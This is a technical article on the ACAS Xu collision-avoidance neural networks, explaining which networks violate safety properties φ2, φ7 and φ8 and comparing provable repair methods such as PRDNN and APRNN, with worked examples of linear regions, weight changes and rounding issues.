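# Repairing ACAS Xu Neural Networks That Violate Their Safety Properties

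## The ACAS Xu networks, their safety properties and the known violations

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to decide whether its own aircraft can continue on course or should turn left or right. It belongs to the ACAS X family (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which engineers have been developing to replace the TCAS equipment on today's airliners. An early ACAS Xu prototype stored its logic in a very large table of numbers. Researchers trained small neural networks to imitate the table using less memory, and 45 of these networks have since become a standard test for software that proves properties of neural networks.

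Thirty-five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate at least one of ten safety properties that researchers specified for them in 2017. The networks have become a standard test for neural network repair, which changes a trained network so that it provably satisfies a property it used to violate. They are useful for this because they are small enough for exact proofs and nobody introduced their faults deliberately. The value of a repair is harder to judge, since it depends on whether the repaired network still gives the advice the lookup table would have given and whether aircraft that follow the advice have fewer dangerous encounters.

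### From one table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to next states with known probabilities and some outcomes are penalised more than others. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes to decisions, to score every action in every state. The resulting lookup table covers 120 million states and holds five scores for each, one per advisory. The advisories are clear of conflict (COC), which means no manoeuvre, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0.

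Seven quantities describe a state. Five of them give the geometry in the horizontal plane, where the "ownship" is the aircraft carrying the system and the "intruder" is the other one:

- ρ, the distance between the two, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading
- v_own, the ownship's speed, in feet per second
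- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Both angles are measured counterclockwise in radians. The sixth quantity, τ, is the time in seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The seventh is the previous advisory, which helps the system avoid switching between left and right from one second to the next.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores vary smoothly still left more than 2 GB, but a version for older certified avionics would have to fit in about 120 MB. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), therefore trained a single network, with all seven quantities as inputs, to reproduce the scores in a thousandth of the memory. Training with ordinary squared error worked poorly because the best and second-best scores are often close together, so a small error can swap them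 and change the advisory. Adding a heavier penalty for errors in the direction that could cause such a swap raised the network's agreement with the table's turning advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that that network took 50 times as long to run as the table and picked a different advisory in 2.02% of the table's states. To reduce the run time, they split the training data into 45 parts, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, and trained a small network on each part, so that only one small network has to run at a time.

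*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 45 networks in general use and released them with its verifier, a program that either proves a property of a network or finds an input that violates it. Each network has five inputs (the geometry), five outputs (the scores), six hidden layers of 50 units, and about 13,000 weights and biases. In a name such as N2,9, the first number stands for the previous advisory and the second for the value of τ. The previous advisories are numbered in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and the values of τ in the order 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. So N2,9 handles the case where the last advisory was weak left and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds.

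These networks select the advisory with the lowest score. The 2018 paper describes a slightly different set, with 45 units per layer, that selects the advisory with the highest score, and the difference causes problems later.

Katz and colleagues describe these research networks as an early prototype, so a fault in them is not evidence of a fault in equipment that flies. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) note that most work on the networks concerns open-loop properties, which constrain a network's output at one moment and do not cover how the encounter unfolds. Teams were still running their tools on an ACAS Xu benchmark at the 2026 verification contest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

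### Linear regions

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero, so at any given input each unit is either on or off. The inputs that share one on/off pattern across the 300 hidden units form a linear region. Every layer is a linear step for those inputs, so the whole network computes a single linear function plus a constant, y = Ax + b. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x| and has two regions, with slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. The regions have flat sides, because some unit's sum is exactly zero along each side, and the function does not jump where two regions meet. Checking a property inside one region is an easy linear programming problem, but checking the whole network is hard because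 the number of regions can grow exponentially with its depth.

### What the properties require

A property pairs a set of inputs with a condition on the outputs. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, write it as φ = (X, Y), where a network N satisfies φ if N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For ACAS Xu, X is usually a box, which gives a range for each of the five inputs, and Y is usually a comparison between scores. An input in X whose output is not in Y is a counterexample, and a network with even one counterexample violates the property.

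Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, φ1 to φ10. Only three of them fail on at least one network they apply to, and repair targets these three.

| | φ2 | φ7 | φ8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | all 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn | N1,9 | N2,9 |
| ρ (ft) | at least 55,947.691 | 0 to 60,760 | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ (rad) | any | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | −3.141592 to −0.75 × 3.141592 |
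| ψ (rad) | any | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| v_own (ft/s) | at least 1,145 | 100 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| v_int (ft/s) | at most 60 | 0 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Required | COC does not have the highest score | neither strong left nor strong right has the lowest score | weak left or COC has the lowest score |

φ2 covers cases where the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and moving at no more than about 36 knots, while the ownship flies at 678 knots or more. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the highest score marks the worst choice. It violates φ2 if it ranks COC, the advisory not to manoeuvre, as the worst of its five options in such a case. This requirement is modest, because a network can satisfy φ2 and still advise a turn, so long as it ranks some other advisory below COC.

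φ7 concerns aircraft that will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds, and rules out strong turns altogether. Its box covers practically every horizontal geometry, which makes it the hardest of the ten to check. In φ8 the vertical margin is the same, the last advisory was weak left, and the intruder is behind and to the right on a nearly parallel course. The network may continue the weak left turn or end it, and nothing else.

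Of the other seven properties, φ1 caps the COC score at 1,500 on the same box as φ2, and φ3 and φ4 rule out COC when the intruder is directly ahead at 1,500 to 1,800 feet. Each of φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 applies to a single network and requires a specific advisory, such as strong right when an intruder is close and approaching from the left.

### Which networks fail

Reluplex searches for a counterexample by extending the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows violations of the ReLU equations and corrects them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after that unit has needed correcting five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

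In 2017 this search found counterexamples to φ2 on 35 of the 36 networks and to φ8 on N2,9. It ran out of time on φ7, but later verifiers found a counterexample to φ7 on N1,9, so that network also counts as unsafe.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34 networks violate φ2, which is now the usual figure. Its experiments used α,β-CROWN, a more recent verifier, which proved that φ2 holds on N3,3 and N4,2. (The paper's full table of results lists N3,3 as a violator and omits N5,3, which looks like a labelling error.) N2,9, which violates φ8, is already among the 34, so only N1,9 is added, making 35 unsafe networks in total. Papers that start from 35 violations of φ2 count 36.

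Rounding probably explains the extra one. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against accumulated error are not a guarantee. An input that narrowly violates a property in one program may satisfy it in another. The problem remains, and Ladner and colleagues describe new rules for 2026 under which a counterexample proves a violation only if it passes a reference check with no tolerance. Counterexamples that pass only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs are classified separately.

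Some violations are more serious than others. Katz and colleagues report that the failures of φ2 were later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and φ2 applies only where that advisory was a turn. Some violations of φ2 may also be faithful copies of the table, though this is hard to confirm without public access to the original table data. Julian and colleagues explain in the 2018 paper that the table contains an extra penalty on COC whenever the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight on. The penalty applies however far apart the aircraft are, and is meant to stop the system from ending an alert too early. At φ2's distances, with an almost stationary intruder, the condition holds for a band of bearings about eight degrees wide, or a little over 2% of all directions.

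φ8 is a different matter. There the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. The developers had already seen the discrepancy in simulation and planned to retrain the network to remove it. So a repair of φ8 at that input can bring the network closer to the table, while a repair of φ2 could take it further away.

### How large the violations are

A verifier that stops at its first counterexample does not show how many exist. Marzari and colleagues estimated the violation rate, the share of a property's input box where the network violates the property. Exact counting was still unfinished after 24 hours on every φ2 case, whereas their approximate method takes about four hours per network.

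The method begins by sampling inputs that violate the property. It cuts the box in two at the median of those samples along one dimension, keeps one half at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count its violating inputs exactly. Scaling that count back up gives an estimate for the whole box that is right on average, but any single run can be far off. The method therefore shrinks each estimate by a factor of 2^β. A run then overshoots the true rate with probability below 2^−β, by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor. The method takes the lowest result from t independent runs as its lower bound, which is too high only if every run overshot. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the chance is below 2^−7, or less than 1%. Running the same procedure on the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound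 on the violation rate.

For N2,7, the violation rate of φ2 lies between 2.35% and 5.22%, the highest lower bound of any network. Across all the networks, the upper bounds range from 2.50% to 5.22%. The violations thus occupy a small part of the input box, but far more than a few isolated points. The bounds are often described as provable, meaning that they are proven to hold with at least 99% confidence.

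*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives newer figures. Li, Chen and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, divide the input space into smaller boxes, and use a verifier to label each one as wholly safe, wholly unsafe or undecided. The resulting bounds do not depend on random sampling. For N3,1, the probability of satisfying φ2 is between 92.3% and 97.2%, so the probability of a violation is at least 2.8%. Marzari and colleagues give a narrower interval for violations in the same network, 1.62% to 4.98%, but it measures an unweighted share of the input box rather than a probability under a Gaussian distribution. The newer study covers nine networks but not N2,7, so it has no tighter bound to replace the 2.35% figure.

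### φ2 the wrong way round

Li and colleagues also state φ2 in reverse. They say the network must not give COC as its best action, and that an output is unsafe when COC has the lowest score. Taken literally, this would forbid COC when a slow aircraft is nine miles away, although COC is the sensible advice there.

The mistake seems to be only in their description. A network that usually answers COC in φ2's box would be unsafe almost everywhere under the reversed reading, yet they report a safe probability above 91% for every network, and at least 98.4% for N1,6, where the previous advisory was already COC. These results fit the ordinary reading, in which a violation means that COC has the highest score. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues write the property this way, as an inequality requiring the score of COC to be no greater than the largest of the other four.

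This confusion is easy to make because in most classifiers, and in the 2018 version of the ACAS Xu networks, the system acts on the highest output, so "COC is not maximal" sounds like "the network does not advise COC". A repair method that enforced the reversed property would produce a network that provably advises starting or continuing a turn for every distant and slow intruder in the box.

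## What counts as a repair

A repair method takes a trained network N and a repair specification, which lists inputs and the outputs required for them. It looks for a network N′ that meets the specification and otherwise behaves as much like N as possible. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) write the requirement as linear inequalities, A·N′(x) ≤ b, that must hold for every input x in the specification. For example, requiring "weak left" to have the lowest score takes four inequalities, one for each competing score.

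Without the requirement to change little else, repair would be trivial. A network that produced the same scores for every input, with weak left lowest and COC second lowest, would satisfy all five properties that apply to N2,9 but be useless for avoiding collisions.

Repair is a harder problem than verification. A verifier checks whether a network with fixed weights satisfies a property for every input in a box, while a repair method determines whether any weights would make it do so. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, attributes the difference to the multiplication of unknowns. In a fixed network, the weights are constants, so each linear region gives linear equations. When the weights can vary, they are multiplied by other unknown values, and the equations become nonlinear. This is why many methods change only one layer at a time.

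*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which a repair succeeds if the failure rate is at most a threshold τ and accuracy falls by at most ε. The paper applies this definition to hidden backdoors, manipulated images and unfair predictions, where a rate is a natural measure. It would be too weak for ACAS Xu. With τ at 6%, N2,7 would pass φ2 without any repair, because its violation rate is almost certainly below 5.22%. A provable repair has to eliminate violations on every input the specification covers and come with a proof that it has done so.

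### Four scopes of specification

"Everywhere in the specification" can still mean very little. A repair of an ACAS Xu network may cover:

- **points**, a finite list of inputs
- **two-dimensional slices**, flat cross-sections of a property's five-dimensional box
- **small five-dimensional boxes** around known faults
- **the whole box** of a property

A slice contains infinitely many inputs, but like a list of points it takes up none of the box's volume.

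Researchers have repaired N2,9 at all four scopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten slices on which the network violated φ8. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) covers the other three scopes, using all five properties that apply to the network (φ1 to φ4 and φ8). Both teams then tested their repaired networks on inputs outside the specification.

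| Scope | Repair specification | Faulty test inputs that stayed faulty | Correct test inputs that became faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 1,368 points sampled from 24 small boxes | 7.4% | 0.45% |
| Slices | 10 slices of φ8's box | 5.3% | 0% |
| Small boxes | the 24 small boxes | 0% | 0.60% |
| Whole boxes | 27,600 pieces covering the boxes of all five properties | none possible | none possible |

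Each of these repairs met its own specification, but only the last produced a network that satisfies the properties. The slice repair left 290 of 5,466 other counterexamples to φ8 unfixed. The point repair did not even fix the 24 boxes its points came from.

The small-box repair looks better than it is. It corrected all 169,625 faulty test inputs outside the boxes. But 0.60% of the roughly 284 million inputs that had satisfied the properties is about 1.7 million new violations, ten times the number it removed. (Tao and colleagues do not state whether they sampled faulty and correct inputs equally densely, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

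### How a successful repair can leave a property false

Tao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-input network. It outputs 0.5x − 0.5 for x between 0 and 2, and a constant 0.5 for x above 2. If a property requires an output between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3, the network violates it for every x above 1.8 in that range.

If we repair only the two ends of the interval, x = 1.5 and x = 3, and two faulty points elsewhere, the network outputs about 0.366x − 0.2 up to x = 2 and 0.8 − 0.134x after that. The output is 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.4 at x = 3, so the point repair succeeds. But at x = 2 the output is 0.532, which is worse than the original 0.5, and the property now fails from about x = 1.64 almost to x = 3, a longer stretch than before.

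Checking the ends is not enough because the network has a corner at x = 2, where two linear regions meet. Within each region the output is a straight line, which cannot rise above the higher of its two end values. So if the corner stays at 2, checking 1.5, 2 and 3 proves the property for the whole interval. The same reasoning works in five dimensions, with the corners of each linear region in place of the ends, so a finite calculation can prove a property for infinitely many inputs. The number of regions makes this difficult. Sotoudeh and Thakur used slices because the available methods for listing linear regions could handle only two dimensions on networks of this size.

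### Measuring the side effects

Three measures describe how a repair performs on a set of test inputs:

- **Efficacy** is the share of the repair specification's inputs that the repaired network gets right. For a provable repair it is 100%.
- **Drawdown** is the accuracy lost on inputs outside the specification. In the ACAS Xu tests all of these inputs were correct beforehand, so drawdown is the share that the repair makes incorrect.
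- **Generalisation** is the accuracy gained on inputs that resemble the repaired ones but lie outside the specification. In the ACAS Xu tests all of these were faulty beforehand, so it is the share that the repair corrects.

In these tests, "correct" means only that the output satisfies the property. φ8 allows either weak left or COC, so a repair could swap one for the other throughout φ8's box and still have zero drawdown. Detecting the swap requires a fidelity measure, which compares the repaired network's advisories with the original's.

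Researchers also disagree about what a minimal change is. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change in the weights, measured by the sum of the changes or by the largest one. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, minimise the largest change in the output over the whole input domain. These measures can differ greatly. In the one-input example, the repair raises the final constant from −0.5 to −0.2, which changes only one number but on its own shifts the output by 0.3 at every input. Tao and colleagues minimise a combination of weight changes and output changes, as a proxy for low drawdown.

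Locality is a stricter requirement. Fu and Li call a repair local if it changes the network's output only in the repaired linear region and the regions that touch it. They also want limited side effects, meaning that a neighbouring region that met the specification before the repair still meets it afterwards.

Soundness and completeness describe the method rather than the repaired network. A sound method never returns a network that breaks its specification. A complete method finds a repair whenever one exists among the changes it is allowed to make. For instance, Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm either finds the smallest repair to a chosen layer or proves that no change to that layer can repair the network. For the ten slices of φ8, it found a solution only in the last layer.

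Methods that keep the linear regions fixed can miss a repair that exists, as the one-input network also shows. Its output is flat beyond x = 2. Suppose the specification requires an output of at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. No straight line can meet all three requirements, because a line that rises by at least 0.1 between 2.5 and 3 will reach at least 0.6 at 3.5. The network can be repaired only by moving a corner in between these points, which changes the linear regions. Tao and colleagues report that Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, does not detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network. The "sound and complete" in the title of Fu and Li's paper therefore holds for a single faulty input, but not for every list of them.

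### Aims that conflict

Locality works against generalisation. The extreme case is a list of corrections that the system consults before running the network. It has perfect efficacy, no drawdown and complete locality, but it corrects only the inputs on the list. Tao and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 100 fog-corrupted images as the specification. The list and REASSURE both had 0% drawdown and 0% generalisation. Repair with their own tool, APRNN, lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.28 percentage points and raised it on other foggy images by 31.53.

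Efficacy can conflict with low drawdown in the same way. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, corrected all 752 photographs in one specification but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points. A form of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) that penalised changes and stopped early did not lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. But it got less than 20% of the 752 right, hardly more than the original network.

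When the specification covers a property's whole input box, it includes every faulty input, so generalisation no longer matters for that property. The remaining question is how much of the network's good advice the repair has kept.

### Guarantees by construction and by later verification

The way a method builds the new network can prove that the repair worked. PRDNN and APRNN turn the specification into linear constraints on the weights, and a theorem about the method guarantees that any solution meets the specification everywhere. If the solver finds no solution, the method reports failure.

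The alternative is to change the network by any means and then run a verifier on the result. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter study the usual form of this, a loop that finds counterexamples, removes them and repeats until the verifier finds no more. The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's last run, and the loop may never reach one because removing one counterexample can create another. Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for some very simple models, such as linear classifiers. For neural networks with bounded input sets, which include the ACAS Xu boxes, they leave the question open even when the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. They show that the loop can run forever with verifiers that stop at any counterexample, as most do, but it did not do so in any of their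 experiments, which included ACAS Xu networks.

This approach also needs a verifier that can finish checking the repaired network. Reluplex timed out on φ7 in 2017, so a repair for φ7 that relied on it could have been correct and still had no guarantee.

Ordinary retraining on faulty inputs offers neither guarantee. Training lowers the average error over a finite set of examples, so it can leave individual examples wrong, and it does not constrain the inputs between them. A failed run also does not show that no repair exists, since other training settings might have worked.

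In Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison on N2,9, fine-tuning increased the network's errors on the points it was trained on, which were sampled from the ten slices. The network originally got only three of these points wrong, but after 1,000 passes through the data, which took 78 minutes, it got 181 wrong. It also got 650 of the 5,466 previously correct test inputs wrong, while the network PRDNN repaired in 21 seconds got none of them wrong. Fine-tuning did correct slightly more of the other counterexamples, leaving 216 against PRDNN's 290. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the training settings after only a small manual search, so better settings might have given a better network. Even if a retrained network got every test input right, that wouldn't prove it satisfies the property. It would count as a provable repair if a verifier then proved the property.

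### Solver tolerance and rounding

These proofs hold for exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. This matters especially for repair, because the smallest change that meets a constraint usually only just meets it. In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, a network must output between −1 and −0.8 at one point and between −0.2 and 0 at another. The smallest repair gives exactly −0.8 and −0.2, so even a tiny rounding error in the wrong direction violates the specification.

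One source of such errors is the solver. PRDNN and APRNN both use Gurobi, which by default accepts solutions that miss a constraint by up to a millionth. Another source is saving the new weights with fewer digits, which changes the network after the proof is complete. Wurm points out that searching for weights among a limited set of values is a different mathematical problem from searching among all real numbers, not just an approximation of it.

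Running the network adds more rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. The result also depends on the order of operations, so two machines with the same weights can compute scores that differ enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied advisories.

A network that passes verification can still violate the verified property when it runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved claims made by a verifier that was supposed to be exact. Szász and colleagues argue that even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly only proves properties of the network as computed in exact arithmetic, and the network that runs may behave differently. Every verifier they tested failed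 on networks built to change their behavior with the precision or order of the arithmetic. These failures are weak evidence about repaired ACAS Xu networks, because nobody builds a collision avoidance network that way.

An independent check is worthwhile whether the guarantee comes from the repair's construction or from a verifier. If it comes from the construction, running a separate verifier on the saved network can catch errors from solver tolerance, storage or programming. This is easiest when the repair keeps the original architecture, as APRNN does. PRDNN produces networks with two linked sets of weights, so a standard verifier would need to be adapted. If the repair already relies on a verifier, a second one can catch errors in the first.

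A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on it. When two tools disagree at the verification contest, Ladner and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. They allow no tolerance, because under a relaxed specification one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly found a "violation" of it. However, the reference check uses floating-point arithmetic, so it cannot fully settle the closest cases.

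A repair method can avoid most of these borderline cases by requiring a margin, for example that COC score at least 0.001 below the highest other score rather than just no higher than it. The margin has to be larger than the combined error from the solver, the storage and the arithmetic, and adding it means changing the network slightly more.

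## Changing one layer of weights by solving constraints

One way to repair a network is to treat its weights as unknowns, turn the repair specification into constraints on them, and use a solver to find the smallest change that meets every constraint. This is hard because each weight in a ReLU network affects both the linear function inside a region and where that region ends.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one output. For inputs of zero or more, it computes

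N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

We can ignore the third unit here because it only deals with negative inputs. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and the output is −x. Above 1, both units are on, and the output is −1. Suppose we double the weight on x in the second unit, so that it computes ReLU(2x − 1). Above 1, the output changes from −1 to x − 1. But the unit now switches on at 0.5 instead of 1, so the border between the two regions moves and the outputs between 0.5 and 1 also change. At x = 0.75, the output rises from −0.75 to −0.25.

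Solvers struggle with this because the output at a fixed input does not change steadily with the weight. At x = 0.75, raising the weight from 1 has no effect until it reaches 4/3, when the unit switches on and the output starts to climb. In an ACAS Xu network, a change to the first layer can switch any of the 300 hidden units on or off, and each pattern gives different equations. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe provable repair of even a single layer as NP-hard, which means every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The last layer is an exception because no ReLU follows it.

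Changing several layers at once is harder still, because the unknown weights multiply each other. Wurm shows that these products alone can make verification hard. In a network with no ReLUs, the standard verification questions are easy when the weights are fixed, but verification becomes at least NP-hard when the weights may vary, even within very narrow ranges.

When a specification covers a region, one choice of weights also has to work for infinitely many inputs. In *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, Cohen and Stricman (2022) give that requirement to an SMT solver, a general-purpose program for logical formulas with arithmetic. Their method can repair networks with up to a few hundred weights, whereas an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. They class the problem as Σ2-complete, one level above NP. Wurm confirms that level only as an upper limit, and only if the weights come from a finite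 set of values. For real-valued weights, the problem belongs to a different class, and its exact difficulty is an open question.

The methods below avoid most of this by changing one layer and by reducing the specification to a finite list of points.

### Finding the smallest change with a verifier

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), Goldberger, Adi and colleagues reverse a verifier's usual task by holding the faulty input constant and having the verifier search for weights.

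The method works if only one layer changes. For a given input, the outputs of the earlier layers are constant, so the changed layer's weighted sums are linear in the unknown weight changes. The later layers form an ordinary network with known weights. Goldberger and colleagues therefore build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes and whose outputs are the original network's scores. They then use a standard verifier to check whether any change of size at most δ gives the required scores. Repeating the check with larger and smaller values of δ narrows down the size of the smallest repair. Correcting several inputs at once requires a copy of the network for each input, with the same weight changes in every copy, and the computation needed can grow exponentially with the copies' combined size.

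The problem is much easier in the last layer because each score there is a weighted sum of fixed numbers, so the constraints are linear in the weights. In one of their examples, the last hidden layer has the values 0 and 2, the outputs are −2 and 2, and the repair has to make the first output at least as high as the second. The weights that multiply the 0 don't affect the outputs. Each output has one weight that multiplies the 2, and raising the first output's weight by 1 and lowering the second's by 1 makes both outputs 0. No repair can keep every weight change smaller than 1.

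Linear programming can minimise either the largest weight change or the sum of the absolute changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur make the sum linear with a standard technique that adds one variable per absolute value. Goldberger and colleagues use linear programming only for the largest change, and say incorrectly that the absolute values in the sum rule it out.

To make an ACAS Xu network satisfy a whole property, Goldberger and colleagues repeated this step in a loop. They started with one known counterexample, and each time the verifier found another, they repaired the last layer of the original network again to correct all the counterexamples found so far. The network was N2,9, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur, and the property allowed only a weak turn or no turn. The first two repairs each changed one weight and the third changed two, none by more than about 0.003. They stopped the run after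 several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repaired network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur accurately summarise this as repairing three points in a few days, but the repair step was probably faster than that suggests. Correcting three points in the last layer is a small problem, so most of the time almost certainly went to verifying the property over its whole box, which PRDNN does not attempt. Still, the loop never produced a network that provably satisfied the property. The counterexamples it found were far apart, so the fault was not confined to one small area.

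Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the method to several layers. They cut the network in two, choose new values for the layer at the cut, and repair each half separately so that the first half produces those values and the second half turns them into the right answer. They search for the values that require the smallest total change to the weights. In a small example, changing two layers instead of one reduces the total change from 2.21 to 2.11. The benefit was tiny in their experiments on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Over 2,000 single-image repairs, the average change fell from 0.0307 to 0.0305 and average accuracy rose from 93.94% to 93.97%, but the search took much longer. They did not test the method on ACAS Xu.

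### Minimising the damage to the original task

A small change to a weight can change the network's output a lot if that weight multiplies a large number. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) therefore minimises the sum of the network's squared error on samples of its original training data and the largest weight change, δ. The constraints require correct outputs at a sample of inputs from the region to be repaired.

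They handle the ReLUs with yes-or-no variables, one per sample for each unit from the repaired layer onward. The result is a mixed-integer quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective in which some variables must be whole numbers. With 100 samples, repairing the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network would need 5,000 yes-or-no variables, and repairing the first hidden layer would need 30,000. Repairing the output layer needs none, which leaves an ordinary quadratic program that standard solvers handle well.

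For their ACAS Xu experiment, Majd and colleagues repaired only the output layer, so they did not need the mixed-integer part. The network was again N2,9, and the property, like φ8, required weak left or COC. They used a verifier to find faulty inputs, which formed two clusters, and ran a repair for each cluster. Both repairs corrected all the listed points. The largest weight change was 0.000098 for one cluster and 0.00114 for the other.

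These figures show that the faults at those points need only a very small correction. The constraints apply only at the sampled points, so the repaired network may still violate the property between them. Majd and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the repaired ACAS Xu network, so it is unclear whether their objective preserved its other advisories better than minimising the weight change would have.

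### Separating the switches from the values

PRDNN removes the non-linearity by giving each layer two sets of weights, which form two channels. The **activation channel** determines which units are on, and the **value channel** computes the output. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the result a decoupled network.

To evaluate it, we run the activation channel like an ordinary ReLU network and record which units are on. Then we pass the same input through the value channel, where each unit outputs its weighted sum if its partner in the activation channel is on, and zero if its partner is off. A value unit with a sum of −1 therefore outputs −1 if its partner is on.

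Copying the original weights into both channels gives a network that computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel unchanged. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove two facts about such changes.

First, at any fixed input, the output is linear in the changed layer's weights. The on/off pattern cannot change, so each ReLU in the value channel just multiplies by 1 or by 0. The channel is then a chain of matrix multiplications, and if only one matrix varies, the product is linear in it. In symbols,

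N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ,

where Δ lists the weight changes and Jₓ, the Jacobian, records how much each output moves per unit change in each weight. For an ordinary network this formula is an approximation that holds near Δ = 0. For a decoupled network it is exact, however large the change.

Second, the linear regions stay where they were, because the activation channel alone determines their borders.

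A requirement A·N′(x) ≤ b at a point x becomes A·JₓΔ ≤ b − A·N(x), a set of linear inequalities in Δ. PRDNN passes the inequalities for all the points to a linear programming solver, which minimises either the total size of the weight changes or the size of the largest one. For a finite list of points, this takes polynomial time. The solver returns the smallest repair to that layer or proves that none exists with the linear regions fixed.

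### The one-input example

In the network from the start of this section, N(0.5) = −0.5 and N(1.5) = −1. Suppose the repair specification requires N(0.5) to be between −1 and −0.8, and N(1.5) to be between −0.2 and 0.

Let Δ₂ be the change to the weight on x in the first unit of the formula, Δ₃ the change to the weight on x in the second unit, and Δ₄ the change to the second unit's constant. (Δ₁ belongs to the unit for negative inputs and stays at zero.) At 0.5 only the first of these units is on, and at 1.5 both are, so

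- N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂
- N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The output at 0.5 must fall to −0.8 or lower, so Δ₂ must be at least 0.6. Setting Δ₂ to 0.6 also lowers the output at 1.5 from −1 to −1.9. Raising that output to −0.2 requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. A unit of Δ₃ contributes more than a unit of Δ₄, so the repair with the smallest sum of changes is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0.

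Putting the same changes into an ordinary network does not work, as a calculation at four inputs shows:

| Input | Required | Original | Decoupled repair | Same changes, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 to −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.733 |
| just below 1 | nothing | −1 | −1.6 | −0.467 |
| just above 1 | nothing | −1 | −0.467 | −0.467 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 to 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the ordinary network, the larger weight makes the second unit switch on at about 0.47 instead of 1, so at 0.5 the unit is on and pushes the output above the limit of −0.8. The decoupled network avoids this because its activation channel still switches that unit on at 1.

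The table also shows that decoupling can make a network's output discontinuous. The output of an ordinary ReLU network never jumps where two regions meet, but the repaired decoupled network's output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.467 at x = 1. In a collision avoidance system, a jump like this could change the advisory abruptly after a tiny movement of either aircraft.

### From points to regions

Because the regions stay fixed, checking their corners covers a specification with infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these corners **key points**. PRDNN finds the linear regions within each shape in the specification, lists their corners, and repairs the corners as ordinary points.

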